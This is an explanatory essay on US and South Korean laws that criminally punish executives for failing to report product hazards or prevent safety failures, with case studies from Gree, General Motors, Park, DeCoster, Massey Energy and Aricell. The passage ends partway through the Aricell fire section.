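Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products in the United States. According to the U.S. Code, they must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product:

- breaks a product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has relied;
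- breaks any other rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces;
- has a defect that might make it seriously hazardous to the public;
- exposes people to an unreasonable danger of being killed or badly hurt.

A company does not have to report if it knows that the CPSC is already adequately informed. The CPSC tells companies that they must report a hazard even if it has hurt nobody, and that many reports lead to no recall or other corrective action.

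The CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, and the CPSC presumes that ten working days are enough. Suppose a laboratory tells a battery company on Monday 1 June that its home battery may catch fire in cold weather. If the result is clear, the report is due on Tuesday. If it is unclear, the company can normally investigate until Monday 15 June, and to take longer it must show that the extra time was reasonable. By comparison, a nuclear supplier has 60 days to evaluate a defect.

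The CPSC is a small agency that oversees more than 15,000 kinds of product, from cribs to all-terrain vehicles, so it depends on companies to report hazards.

### When silence becomes a crime

A company that "knowingly" fails to report faces a civil penalty. For this purpose, the Act treats people as knowing what a reasonable person taking due care would have known, so a negligent company can be liable.

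The crime requires a "knowing and willful" failure to report, and carries up to five years in prison. It applies to any director, officer or agent who authorises, orders or carries out the violation. In criminal law, courts normally take "willful" to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A head of the battery division would therefore probably not be guilty if they read the test result but did not know about the duty to report.

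*Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (Chung, Cercone and Morrell, 2025) explains that for decades the authorities enforced the duty to report hazards only through civil penalties on companies. This was partly because, until 2008, the crime was only a misdemeanour, and prosecutors could not charge anyone unless the CPSC had first sent the company a notice of noncompliance. The CPSC could hardly send a notice about a defect that the company had hidden from it. In 2008 Congress removed the notice requirement and made the crime a felony.

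### What Simon Chu and Charley Loh knew

In the United States, Gree USA sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent, Gree Electric Appliances of Zhuhai. Charley Loh was Gree USA's chief executive and Simon Chu its chief administrative officer. Both were part-owners, and together with Loh's brother, the finance chief, they "effectively controlled" the company, according to a court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

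The following account relies mainly on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). Prosecutors wrote it to win a long sentence, but they based the sequence of events on exhibits the jury had seen.

In July 2012 Loh and Chu saw a YouTube video of one of their dehumidifiers burning. Loh knew that some of the machines could overheat and catch fire, and warned that the company should recall them. Over the next two months they learned of defects from several sources, sent the CPSC's Recall Handbook to other officers, and discussed the civil and criminal liability they could face for withholding what they knew.

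On 19 September 2012 they met representatives of the Chinese manufacturer. The meeting confirmed the causes of the fires, which included plastics that did not meet the flame-resistance standards of UL, a safety-testing organisation. Those present agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months instead of reporting the defects.

Customers and insurers continued to report fires. An outside laboratory confirmed the hazard, and the executives' lawyer told them they had to report it. They kept selling the dehumidifiers to retailers with certificates stating that the machines met UL's standards. Between January and April 2013 alone, their companies sold 285,596 of them.

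They filed an initial report with the CPSC in March 2013, about six months after the September meeting, and did not mention the defects they knew about. In a fuller report in April, they described the machines as "safe for use as intended". Sales stopped in June. Loh and Chu later received bonuses of more than $6 million for their work on the dehumidifiers.

### The harm

In September 2013 the companies recalled more than 2.2 million dehumidifiers. Loh and Chu's companies had sold more than 1.8 million of them. Prosecutors linked the recalled machines to 450 fires and more than $19 million in property damage.

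One family bought a dehumidifier on 19 December 2012, three months after the meeting. In 2017 it set fire to their home, causing at least $528,300 in damage and forcing them into temporary housing for about 11 months. A prompt report might have taken the machine off sale before they bought it.

Prosecutors also told the court about three deaths. A married couple died in a closet, trapped by a fire that, according to a lawsuit, a Gree dehumidifier caused. An elderly woman died in April 2019 after a fire involving a machine that the company had recalled in 2013, so a recall does not reach every owner. The jury did not have to decide whether the dehumidifiers caused these deaths, because failing to report a hazard is an offence even if no one is harmed.

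### The verdict and the sentences

A grand jury indicted both men in March 2019, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025). After a six-day trial, the jury returned the same verdicts for each on 16 November 2023.

| Charge | Verdict | Sentence on 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the CPSC | Guilty | Loh 40 months, Chu 38 months |
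| Failure to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act | Guilty | The same terms, served at the same time |
| Wire fraud | Not guilty | None |

If wire fraud had been the only charge, Loh and Chu would have gone free, as the Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner did. To convict someone of failing to report, prosecutors do not have to prove that the silence was part of a scheme to obtain money by deception.

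Prosecutors had asked for ten years in prison for each man and a fine of $250,000 to $500,000. The defence asked for probation. Judge Dale Fischer said that probation or even a short prison term would be "unacceptable", according to Arnold & Porter. The defendants argued that they had deceived only the regulator, which lost no money. Fischer replied that deceiving the agency responsible for product safety also victimised consumers. She set the loss at between $9.5 million and $25 million, which raised the recommended sentence, and refused to treat Chu as a minor participant because he owned a third of the company, knew about the defect and gained from the delay.

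The judge fined Loh $12,000 and Chu $5,000, and ordered three years of supervision after prison. Together, the fines are less than 0.3 percent of the bonuses, so the prison terms make up almost all of the punishment.

Loh was due to report to prison by 15 September 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Judgment and Probation/Commitment Order* (2025). Both men have appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The court does not appear to have published a ruling yet. If it overturns the convictions, it will also void the only prison sentences imposed under this law.

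The companies had already agreed in 2016 to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million, then a record. In October 2021 the Chinese parent and its Hong Kong sales company signed a deferred prosecution agreement, and Gree USA pleaded guilty. The total cost to the three companies was $91 million, including a $500,000 criminal fine for Gree USA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

A defence lawyer complained of a two-tiered justice system, in which the Chinese parent received a deferred prosecution while two US executives went to prison (Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025)). The complaint has some force, because the parent's representatives attended the September meeting and the parent admitted responsibility for its employees' crimes. Prosecutors also counted two senior vice-presidents and two managers at Gree's Hong Kong company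 as participants, but the indictment charged only Loh and Chu. However, lenience towards others does not weaken the case against the two men.

### Why nobody at General Motors was charged

General Motors hid a defect in its ignition switches from the regulator for about 20 months, more than three times as long as Loh and Chu waited. The defect was linked to 124 deaths. The company forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors never charged an employee.

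Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, gave his reasons at a news conference in September 2015 (Insurance Journal, 2015). He said that a carmaker's employees, unlike people in many other industries, could lawfully put a potentially deadly product on the market. Hiding the problem from the regulator was a crime, but responsibility for reporting it was spread so widely that no single person could be held to account. Each employee might have known only part of the story and taken only one step in a "chain of actions". Prosecutors also had to prove criminal intent.

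The company dismissed 15 employees, including a quality control executive and two lawyers who handled product lawsuits, and in their agreement with the company, prosecutors praised it for "terminating wrongdoers". But an employer can dismiss someone for carelessness or for failing to pass on a warning, and neither proves an intent to deceive the regulator.

Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, told Common Dreams (2015) that the outcome showed "a weakness in the law not a weakness in the facts". He accused General Motors of paying lobbyists to keep criminal penalties out of the vehicle safety statute since 1966. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal were backing a bill that would have made knowing and wilful violations of vehicle safety rules a crime, according to Autoblog (2015).

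Such a law would have brought the rules for cars closer to those for household appliances, since the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes motor vehicles. It would not have solved the problem of knowledge split among employees. If an engineer knew that the switch slipped and a lawyer knew that the airbags had failed in crashes, but neither knew both facts, a jury might find that neither had knowingly withheld a safety defect.

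### What the TREAD Act punishes

Congress had already added a crime to the vehicle safety statute in 2000 through the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, passed after fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. The maximum sentence is 15 years, three times that under the Consumer Product Safety Act, but the crime is much narrower.

| | Consumer Product Safety Act | TREAD Act |
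|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Failing to report a dangerous product | Lying about, or concealing, facts in the records and reports that a carmaker must give the regulator |
| Mental state | Knowing and wilful | A specific intention to mislead the regulator |
| Harm required | None | The defect must have caused death or serious injury |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 15 years |

The TREAD Act also has a safe harbour that protects people from punishment if they did not know at the time that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident, and they correct the report within a reasonable time. Prosecutors can bring a case only if the Secretary of Transportation asks them to.

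The TREAD Act crime covers a carmaker's regular reports and its answers to the regulator's inquiries. An executive who fails to send the regulator a defect notice may not commit this crime, because the duty to send one is in a different section of the vehicle safety statute. In the General Motors case, prosecutors instead used general criminal laws, accusing the company of a scheme to conceal the defect and of wire fraud.

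### What made the Gree case provable

The law gave Loh and Chu little room to argue about when their duty began. Information that "reasonably supports" the conclusion that a product is defective is enough to trigger the duty, so prosecutors did not have to show that the company had formally reached that conclusion about the dehumidifiers. The vehicle statute instead ties a carmaker's duty to its good-faith decision that a defect affects safety, which gives the company a reason to delay deciding.

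The short deadline also helped. Ten working days after the September meeting, the two men could not plausibly claim to be still investigating, and they waited about six months before reporting. If the rule had allowed a "reasonable time", their lawyers could have presented some of that delay as caution.

The evidence also showed what each man knew. Prosecutors had Loh's own tape-recorded meetings, emails, company presentations and sworn testimony from an earlier civil case. The Recall Handbook showed that both men knew about the duty to report, and the lawyer's warning made it hard for them to claim an honest mistake. Loh and Chu ignored their legal advice, unlike Joseph Shea of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who was protected because he followed his.

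Above all, Gree USA was so small that the people who learned of the fires also decided whether to report them. This is true of few large manufacturers. A British-style statement of responsibilities, naming one executive who must report hazards, would have made it harder for General Motors' managers to blame one another. But under a law requiring wilfulness, the named executive would still escape liability if nobody passed on the findings.

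The CPSC and prosecutors have since pursued Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of air conditioners. In 2010 the company told the CPSC that it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16, according to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026). A woman died in a fire in 2016, and the company recalled the machines only in 2021. It paid a civil penalty of $16,025,000, pleaded guilty in August 2025 and received an $8 million criminal fine in April 2026. The company had kept count of the fires, so prosecutors could compare that count with the number it reported to the CPSC.

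## Food and drugs: conviction for the position held, without proof of knowledge

Prosecutors could convict the two Gree executives because tapes and emails showed what each of them knew. They do not need such evidence in food and drug cases. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship contaminated food or drugs across state lines, and a jury can convict an executive who had the power to prevent the shipment but knew nothing about it. This is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, also called the Park doctrine after the second of the two Supreme Court cases that established it.

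### The drug wholesaler and the supermarket president

The Act punishes "any person" who ships adulterated or misbranded food or drugs, or who causes them to become adulterated while holding them for sale. Food counts as adulterated if a company keeps it in insanitary conditions where filth may have got into it, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone fell ill. The Act does not mention corporate officers.

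*United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned the president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him on three counts but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. An appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought only the company was liable. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company acts only through people, and that dishonest businesses would treat a fine on the company alone as a licence fee. Everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment was therefore guilty, whether or not they knew it was illegal. Frankfurter declined to define who had such a share and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

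John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse. After another letter to Park, they returned in March 1972 and found that conditions had improved but rodents were still contaminating food. The company pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where a jury convicted him on five counts and the judge fined him $50 on each.

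In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors must prove that the food was adulterated, that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They do not have to prove that he knew about the violation or took part in it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not require what is "objectively impossible", so a defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

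Park never asked the judge to put that defence to the jury. He testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates, and that after the 1972 letter a colleague assured him the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. Prosecutors answered with the 1970 letter. Largely the same people were responsible for sanitation at both warehouses, so Park already knew that delegating to them had failed once. The British regulator's case against Carlos Abarca was similar, because he too had relied on an assurance without testing it.

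The maximum penalties for an individual are now much higher than Park's $250 fine, according to *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, a count of US food prosecutions published on Marler Blog by a lawyer who represents poisoning victims.

| | Misdemeanour | Felony |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must show besides the violation | Nothing about knowledge or intent | Intent to defraud or mislead, or an earlier conviction under the Act |
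| Maximum prison term | 1 year | 3 years |
| Maximum fine | $100,000, or $250,000 if someone died | $250,000 |

A court can instead set the fine at twice the gain or loss from the crime. Justice Stewart pointed out in his dissent in Park's case that an earlier conviction is enough to make a second one a felony, so an officer convicted twice without knowing of either violation could face three years in prison.

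### The DeCosters and the 2010 salmonella outbreak

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. This account comes from the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella in 2006, and the number of positive tests rose each year until 2010. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that had bought them, and the result was negative. The law did not yet require egg tests. The DeCosters had eliminated salmonella from their Maine farms by following two consultants' advice, and they hired the same consultants for Iowa in 2009. They later accepted that they had not carried out the consultants' measures effectively there.

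The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. That August, FDA inspectors at Quality Egg found live and dead rodents, holes in the walls, and manure piled to the rafters in a building near the hens. The company's eggs were contaminated at about 39 times the national rate. Investigators also learned that employees had falsified safety records, lied to auditors and bribed a Department of Agriculture egg inspector.

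Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales. Judge Mark Bennett also found no evidence that they had known. He still sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, because conditions at the farms were "egregious", the men had ignored the positive tests, and they knew that employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

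The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people who did nothing wrong themselves. Business groups supported them, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which pointed out in its brief that the Supreme Court had approved fines under the doctrine but never a prison term (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *United States v. DeCoster*, 2015).

The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, and each judge gave different reasons:

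- Judge Murphy held that the DeCosters were paying for their own negligence in failing to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts. She also held that the Constitution allows a crime without a mental state if it protects public welfare, the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress intended it. In her view, even the one-year maximum was relatively small.
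- Judge Gruender agreed only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He read Park's case as requiring negligence before an officer can be convicted for a subordinate's violation, partly because prison without it would raise serious constitutional doubts.
- Judge Beam dissented. The government had conceded that nobody at the company was known to have realised that the eggs were contaminated, and he thought that prison required a guilty mind. He added that salmonella is an inherent risk of egg farming.

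The ruling therefore allows prison without proof of knowledge, but it gives only weak support for imprisoning an officer who was not negligent. According to FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years*, all three judges appeared to agree that imprisoning an officer merely for a subordinate's conduct would be unconstitutional.

Under the DeCosters' plea agreements, the judge decided the facts for sentencing on the balance of the evidence, and no jury had found them negligent beyond reasonable doubt. They had objected to this kind of fact-finding on constitutional grounds but dropped the objection on appeal, so a future defendant could still raise it. The full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case in September 2016, although three judges wanted to, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*. The Supreme Court declined to take it in May 2017, according to Liskow's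 *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*.

### Stewart Parnell, who knew

Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanut products caused a salmonella outbreak with 714 confirmed cases and nine deaths. He and his brother Michael, a broker, had emailed each other about shipping products they knew had tested positive. A jury convicted Stewart Parnell of conspiracy, fraud, obstruction and selling adulterated food. He received 28 years in prison, more than a hundred times the DeCosters' term. Michael received 20 years, and the plant's quality assurance manager, Mary Wilkerson, received five years for obstruction.

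Parnell's sentence was so long mainly because prosecutors could add fraud charges. Each count of wire fraud carries up to 20 years, compared with three years for the food and drug felony. The number of deaths mattered much less. Eric and Ryan Jensen's cantaloupes killed 33 people, but prosecutors presented no evidence that the brothers knew of the contamination, and a judge gave them probation with six months of home detention.

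Prosecutors can also use the misdemeanour when a fraud case fails. Paul Kruse, the former president of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, stood trial on charges of concealing what the company knew about a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The trial ended in 2022 with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal. The next year prosecutors dropped the felony charges, and Kruse pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour and paid $100,000. Prosecutors had no such lesser charge to use against Boeing's Mark Forkner after his acquittal.

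Prosecutors have also used the misdemeanour against a manager who interfered with safety testing. Ravi Chermala, who directed quality assurance at a plant that made Kellogg's cereal, admitted telling subordinates to alter the plant's programme for detecting pathogens and to withhold information from Kellogg's. He pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours in October 2022.

### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

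Marler Blog lists 18 food prosecutions in 40 years, including those that did not rely on the doctrine, in the United States, where food makes an estimated 48 million people ill each year. Twelve people went to prison in those cases. Of the twelve, only the DeCosters appear to have been imprisoned for the strict-liability misdemeanour alone. The blog reports nobody since, though the court never announced Chermala's sentence. The list leaves out drug and medical device cases. In 2011, for example, a federal judge in Pennsylvania upheld a nine-month sentence for a corporate officer convicted of the same misdemeanour.

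Prosecutors have been cautious in choosing defendants. Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018) found in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* that prosecutors had largely limited cases to people who allegedly knew of the misconduct or were involved in it. Gurney, Shapiro and Mays observe in *The Crime of Doing Nothing* that prosecutors traditionally charged only officers who were personally responsible or on notice. Both articles are by lawyers who criticise the doctrine and would have reason to point out abuses. The Jensens are an exception, if prosecutors' evidence against them was complete.

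### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In *Executive Order 14294* (White House, 2025), signed on 9 May 2025, President Trump declared strict-liability offences "generally disfavored" and told prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful. The order may not cover the Park misdemeanour, because it defines a criminal regulatory offence as a federal regulation enforceable by a criminal penalty, and the misdemeanour is in a statute. Some of the order's criteria, including the harm caused and the defendant's specialised knowledge of the industry, would also favour prosecution after a large outbreak.

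Officials can still follow the order's policy in cases it does not strictly cover. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), the FDA's parent, listed 14 criminal regulatory offences that the FDA enforces, seven of them strict liability. It also said that criminal enforcement should give priority to deliberate misconduct, and that it would evaluate alternatives to strict liability where appropriate.

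In September 2025, the Justice Department also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had handled these prosecutions. A new unit took over the branch's criminal food work, along with 23 of the branch's prosecutors.

Prosecutors have since dropped at least one major food case. According to IBTimes UK's *DOJ Dropped Secret Criminal Charges Against Baby Formula Giant Abbott*, the Justice Department spent more than three years investigating Abbott Laboratories over insanitary conditions at an infant formula plant in Michigan, then closed the criminal investigation, charged no executive and sought civil penalties instead. Four babies who drank formula from the plant had fallen ill, and two had died. A former employee had told the FDA that managers falsified records and released untested formula. Scientists never matched bacteria from the plant to those in the babies, which would have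 made it hard to prove that the formula caused the deaths. But the misdemeanour requires only insanitary conditions that may have contaminated the food, so the lack of a match would not have ruled out that charge.

The executive order does not fully explain the retreat, because prosecutors have also declined to prosecute a case despite evidence of knowledge. CBS News' *Probe of Alibaba unearthed evidence it knowingly let dangerous drugs be sold* describes the settlement in that case as part of a wider pullback on corporate food, drug and device cases. *Food safety and corruption* (Gremillion, 2026) predicts that companies will invest less in food safety as a result, though it is too early to test this.

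Prosecutions have not stopped altogether. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) notes several criminal cases against individuals over medical devices in 2025, and in May 2026 a company, the cheese maker Abuelito, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. Holland & Knight's *DOJ Directive Signals FDA-Regulated Industries May Be Subject To Enhanced Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in October the Justice Department's new fraud division named the Act in a directive to its prosecutors. Because that directive concerns fraud, it may lead to more felony cases without reviving misdemeanour cases against officers who did not know. Past cases were so few that a quiet year or two would not prove that prosecutors have abandoned the doctrine.

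### Is it fair to punish an officer who did not know?

Justice Murphy set out the basic objection in his dissent in Dotterweich's case. He argued that guilt is personal and that courts should not attach the stigma of a crime to someone who neither took part in it nor knew of it unless Congress has clearly told them to. He accepted that shareholders might hold a negligent president liable for mismanagement.

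The Court replied that somebody must bear the risk of contaminated products, and that an officer at least has the opportunity to find out about the danger, whereas consumers are "wholly helpless". In Park's case it added that executives take these jobs voluntarily, and that the law demands no more vigilance than the public has a right to expect of them. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses removed the amendment.

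The reply is convincing for the officers in the later cases, because Park had received a written warning and the DeCosters had four years of positive tests. A rule requiring knowledge would have rewarded them for not looking further. The British Parliament's commission complained that bankers had also avoided looking further.

The case for convicting without proof of knowledge is less convincing when the officer was careful. Suppose a dairy's president has good procedures and checks that staff follow them, but a night supervisor secretly bypasses the pasteuriser and forges the temperature log. The president chose the job and had authority over the supervisor. If "power" to prevent a violation means only authority, a jury could convict her although no reasonable check would have caught the bypass. If it means what she could actually have done, the doctrine is close to a negligence rule, which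 is how Stewart and Gruender understood it. The Court said that a responsible share implies "some measure of blameworthiness", but it did not require prosecutors to prove negligence separately.

Dotterweich's own case is hard to judge on this point. Murphy found no evidence that he knew about the drugs, but under the Act, a dealer that received goods in good faith with a signed guarantee from the supplier was immune from prosecution for shipping them, and so were its officers. Buffalo Pharmacal had no such guarantee.

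Requiring negligence would protect the careful president without excusing executives who avoid bad news. It would also make cases harder to win, since prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt what a careful executive would have done. A careful officer now depends heavily on prosecutors' restraint. According to Medmarc's *FDA Prosecution under the Park Doctrine*, the FDA's criteria for recommending these prosecutions include an officer's position and authority and any failure to heed warnings, but they are not binding. Critics on opposite sides want firmer rules. Bentivoglio and colleagues ask for formal safeguards against overreach. The victims' lawyer behind Marler Blog asks the Justice Department to publish its charging guidelines, arguing that companies cannot be deterred by a threat they cannot predict. The department's manual covers when prosecutors should consult Washington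 about a Park case, but gives no guidance on when to bring one.

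## Deaths at work: the Upper Big Branch mine and South Korea's 2022 law

US mine safety law requires prosecutors to prove what an executive did or agreed to, whereas US food law lets them convict an executive for the position held. After an explosion killed 29 coal miners in West Virginia in 2010, prosecutors needed more than five years to convict the chief executive. He was sentenced to a year in prison, less time than three of his subordinates received. South Korea's 2022 law makes chief executives personally responsible for their company's safety system, so a prosecutor can start from a death and examine what the chief executive had done to prevent it.

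### What Don Blankenship knew

The Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy, exploded on 5 April 2010. Federal investigators concluded that a small methane fire spread because coal dust had built up in the tunnels and the company had put down too little crushed stone to stop the dust burning.

Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive, received output figures from the mine every half hour. In a 2005 memo he told the superintendents of his underground mines to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except run coal, and gave construction work on the ventilation system as an example. A week later he wrote again to deny that safety came second.

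Inspectors found more than 500 violations at the mine in 2009. Many involved poor ventilation and piles of combustible material, and Blankenship heard about the violations daily, according to Wilson's summary of the case in the Wake Forest Law Review. William Ross, a former federal ventilation specialist whom Massey had hired as a safety adviser, reported in 2009 that the mines had too few workers to follow the rules and that some managers considered the output worth the fines. Blankenship read a memo of Ross's concerns and said, in a phone call he recorded himself, that it would be a terrible document to have to hand over in a lawsuit if miners died.

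### The charges and the split verdict

Prosecutors could therefore show what Blankenship knew, but it was harder to prove that he had agreed with anyone to break the law. They charged him with conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards and to obstruct federal mine inspectors. They also brought two charges over a statement to investors, issued after the explosion, that Massey did not condone safety violations. Together the charges carried up to 30 years in prison.

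The prosecution argued that Blankenship and his managers had knowingly run the mine with too little money and too few people to comply with safety rules. Its main witness was Chris Blanchard, who ran the subsidiary and testified under immunity. Blanchard said Blankenship thought it cheaper to pay fines than to prevent violations, but under cross-examination he denied that he and Blankenship had conspired.

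On 3 December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate safety standards and acquitted him of everything else. The conviction was for a misdemeanour, as Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017) explains, and the judge imposed the maximum of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The docket of the Southern District of West Virginia (2017) records a year of supervision after release.

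The maximum was low because a first wilful violation of a mine safety standard carries at most a year in prison, however many people die, and conspiracy to commit a misdemeanour cannot carry a longer sentence than the misdemeanour itself. Most of the 30 years came from the charges about investors. Boeing's Dennis Muilenburg was also charged over what he told investors, but not over the aircraft.

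| Person | Position | Crime | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hughart | Head of another group of Massey mines | Conspiring to obstruct inspectors and violate safety standards | 42 months |
| Hughie Stover | Head of security at Upper Big Branch | Lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents | 36 months |
| Gary May | Superintendent at Upper Big Branch | Conspiring to obstruct inspectors | 21 months |
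| Don Blankenship | Chairman and chief executive of Massey | Conspiring to violate safety standards | 12 months |

The three subordinates received longer terms because they had committed felonies, and investigators could trace specific acts to them. Staff at Massey's mines warned those underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to hide violations. May also admitted having a methane monitor rewired so that it would not shut down a mining machine. Hughart told the court that Blankenship had ordered the warnings, but the jury acquitted Blankenship of obstructing the inspectors. As at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the written evidence was strongest against the people who carried out the acts.

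On appeal, Blankenship's lawyers argued in the *Blankenship Appeal Brief* that the judge had let the jury convict without finding that he knew his conduct was unlawful or intended any wilful violation. They also objected that the indictment did not identify the safety standards he allegedly conspired to break. Wynn (2017), writing for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel, rejected the appeal. According to the summary in Justia's *United States v. Blankenship, No. 16-4193 (4th Cir. 2017)* (2017), the jury could find that he acted "willfully" if he showed reckless disregard for whether his acts or omissions would lead to violations. This reading matters for senior managers, who rarely order a violation but may keep cutting staff after repeated warnings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

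After the trial, the government gave Blankenship documents that Justice Department policy required it to produce beforehand. He lost his second appeal because the court did not think the documents would have changed the verdict (Justia, *United States v. Blankenship, No. 20-6330 (4th Cir. 2021)*).

### Section 110(c) of the Mine Act

Federal mine law also allows individual managers to be penalised without a conspiracy charge. Under section 110(c) of the Mine Act, if a company that operates a mine violates a mandatory safety standard, any director, officer or agent who "knowingly authorized, ordered, or carried out" the violation faces the same civil penalties, fines and imprisonment as the operator. An agent is anyone in charge of all or part of a mine, or of the miners in it, so the provision covers foremen as well as vice-presidents. The statute caps an ordinary civil penalty at $50,000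 per violation, before adjustment for inflation.

The commission that hears mine safety disputes interprets "knowingly" to include a person who had reason to know of the violation, so a manager cannot avoid a civil penalty simply by not looking. The government must still connect the manager to a particular violation. That connection is obvious for a foreman who keeps a crew cutting coal while the methane monitor is broken, but much less obvious for an executive who cut the maintenance budget a year earlier, and the penalties have usually fallen on supervisors at the mine. The law also refers to directors, officers and agents of the company that operates the mine, so the chief executive of a parent company could argue that it does not cover him.

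### What South Korea requires of a chief executive

In December 2018 a conveyor belt killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old subcontracted worker at a South Korean power station. The courts acquitted the power company and its chief executive. They found that the company did not direct the subcontractor's workers in practice and that its chief executive had no specific duty to take the missing precautions, according to a critical commentary, 오마이뉴스's *유족과 합의하면 모든 게 바뀐다... 제대로 책임 물으려면* (2026). The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which took effect on 27 January 2022, was meant to close this gap.

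The Act applies to the "responsible managing officer", defined as the person who represents the business and has general authority over it, or who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". This person must:

- set up and run a safety management system, with enough staff and money to prevent accidents;
- after an accident, make and carry out a plan to stop it happening again;
- make sure the company obeys safety orders from the authorities;
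- take the management measures needed for the company to comply with other safety laws.

The duties extend to contractors' workers at places the company actually controls. A presidential decree, reproduced in 법제처's *중대재해처벌법* (2025), sets out what the system must include. For example, the officer must check at least every six months that the procedure for finding and fixing hazards works, and must give the company's safety managers the authority and budget to do their jobs. A chief executive who denies the safety department the budget it needs has therefore breached a duty of his own, even if he never speaks to anyone in it.

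If a breach leads to a death, the officer faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $750,000, or both. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won if one accident injures at least two people badly enough to need six months' treatment, or if three people develop an occupational disease from the same cause within a year. A repeat offence within five years raises the maximum by half. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won unless it was careful in supervising the work. Similar rules cover members of the public who die because of defective products, public buildings or transport.

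A manager convicted under the Act can avoid prison despite the one-year minimum, because a judge can impose a fine instead and Korean courts can suspend prison terms of up to three years. The Act exempts businesses with fewer than five employees, and it did not apply to those with fewer than 50 until January 2024.

Under South Korea's 2022 law, prosecutors must prove that the chief executive neglected a duty and that the neglect led to the death. They do not have to prove that the executive agreed with anyone to break a safety rule. US prosecutors had to infer a conspiracy from Blankenship's budgets and staffing decisions, which would have been the core of a Korean case.

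### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024 lithium batteries exploded on the second floor of a factory in Hwaseong, near Seoul, where workers were inspecting and packing them. The fire killed 23 people: 17 Chinese citizens, one Lao citizen and five Koreans. Partitions and a temporary wall stood between the work area and the exit, and 21 victims were found on the far side of them, according to The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026). Another battery had exploded at the site two days earlier.

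Investigators found that Aricell, the company that owned the factory, had held no fire drills, skipped heat inspections and altered fire compartments without permission. It had also used workers an agency had supplied illegally, including 20 of the dead, according to The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO’s sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case*.

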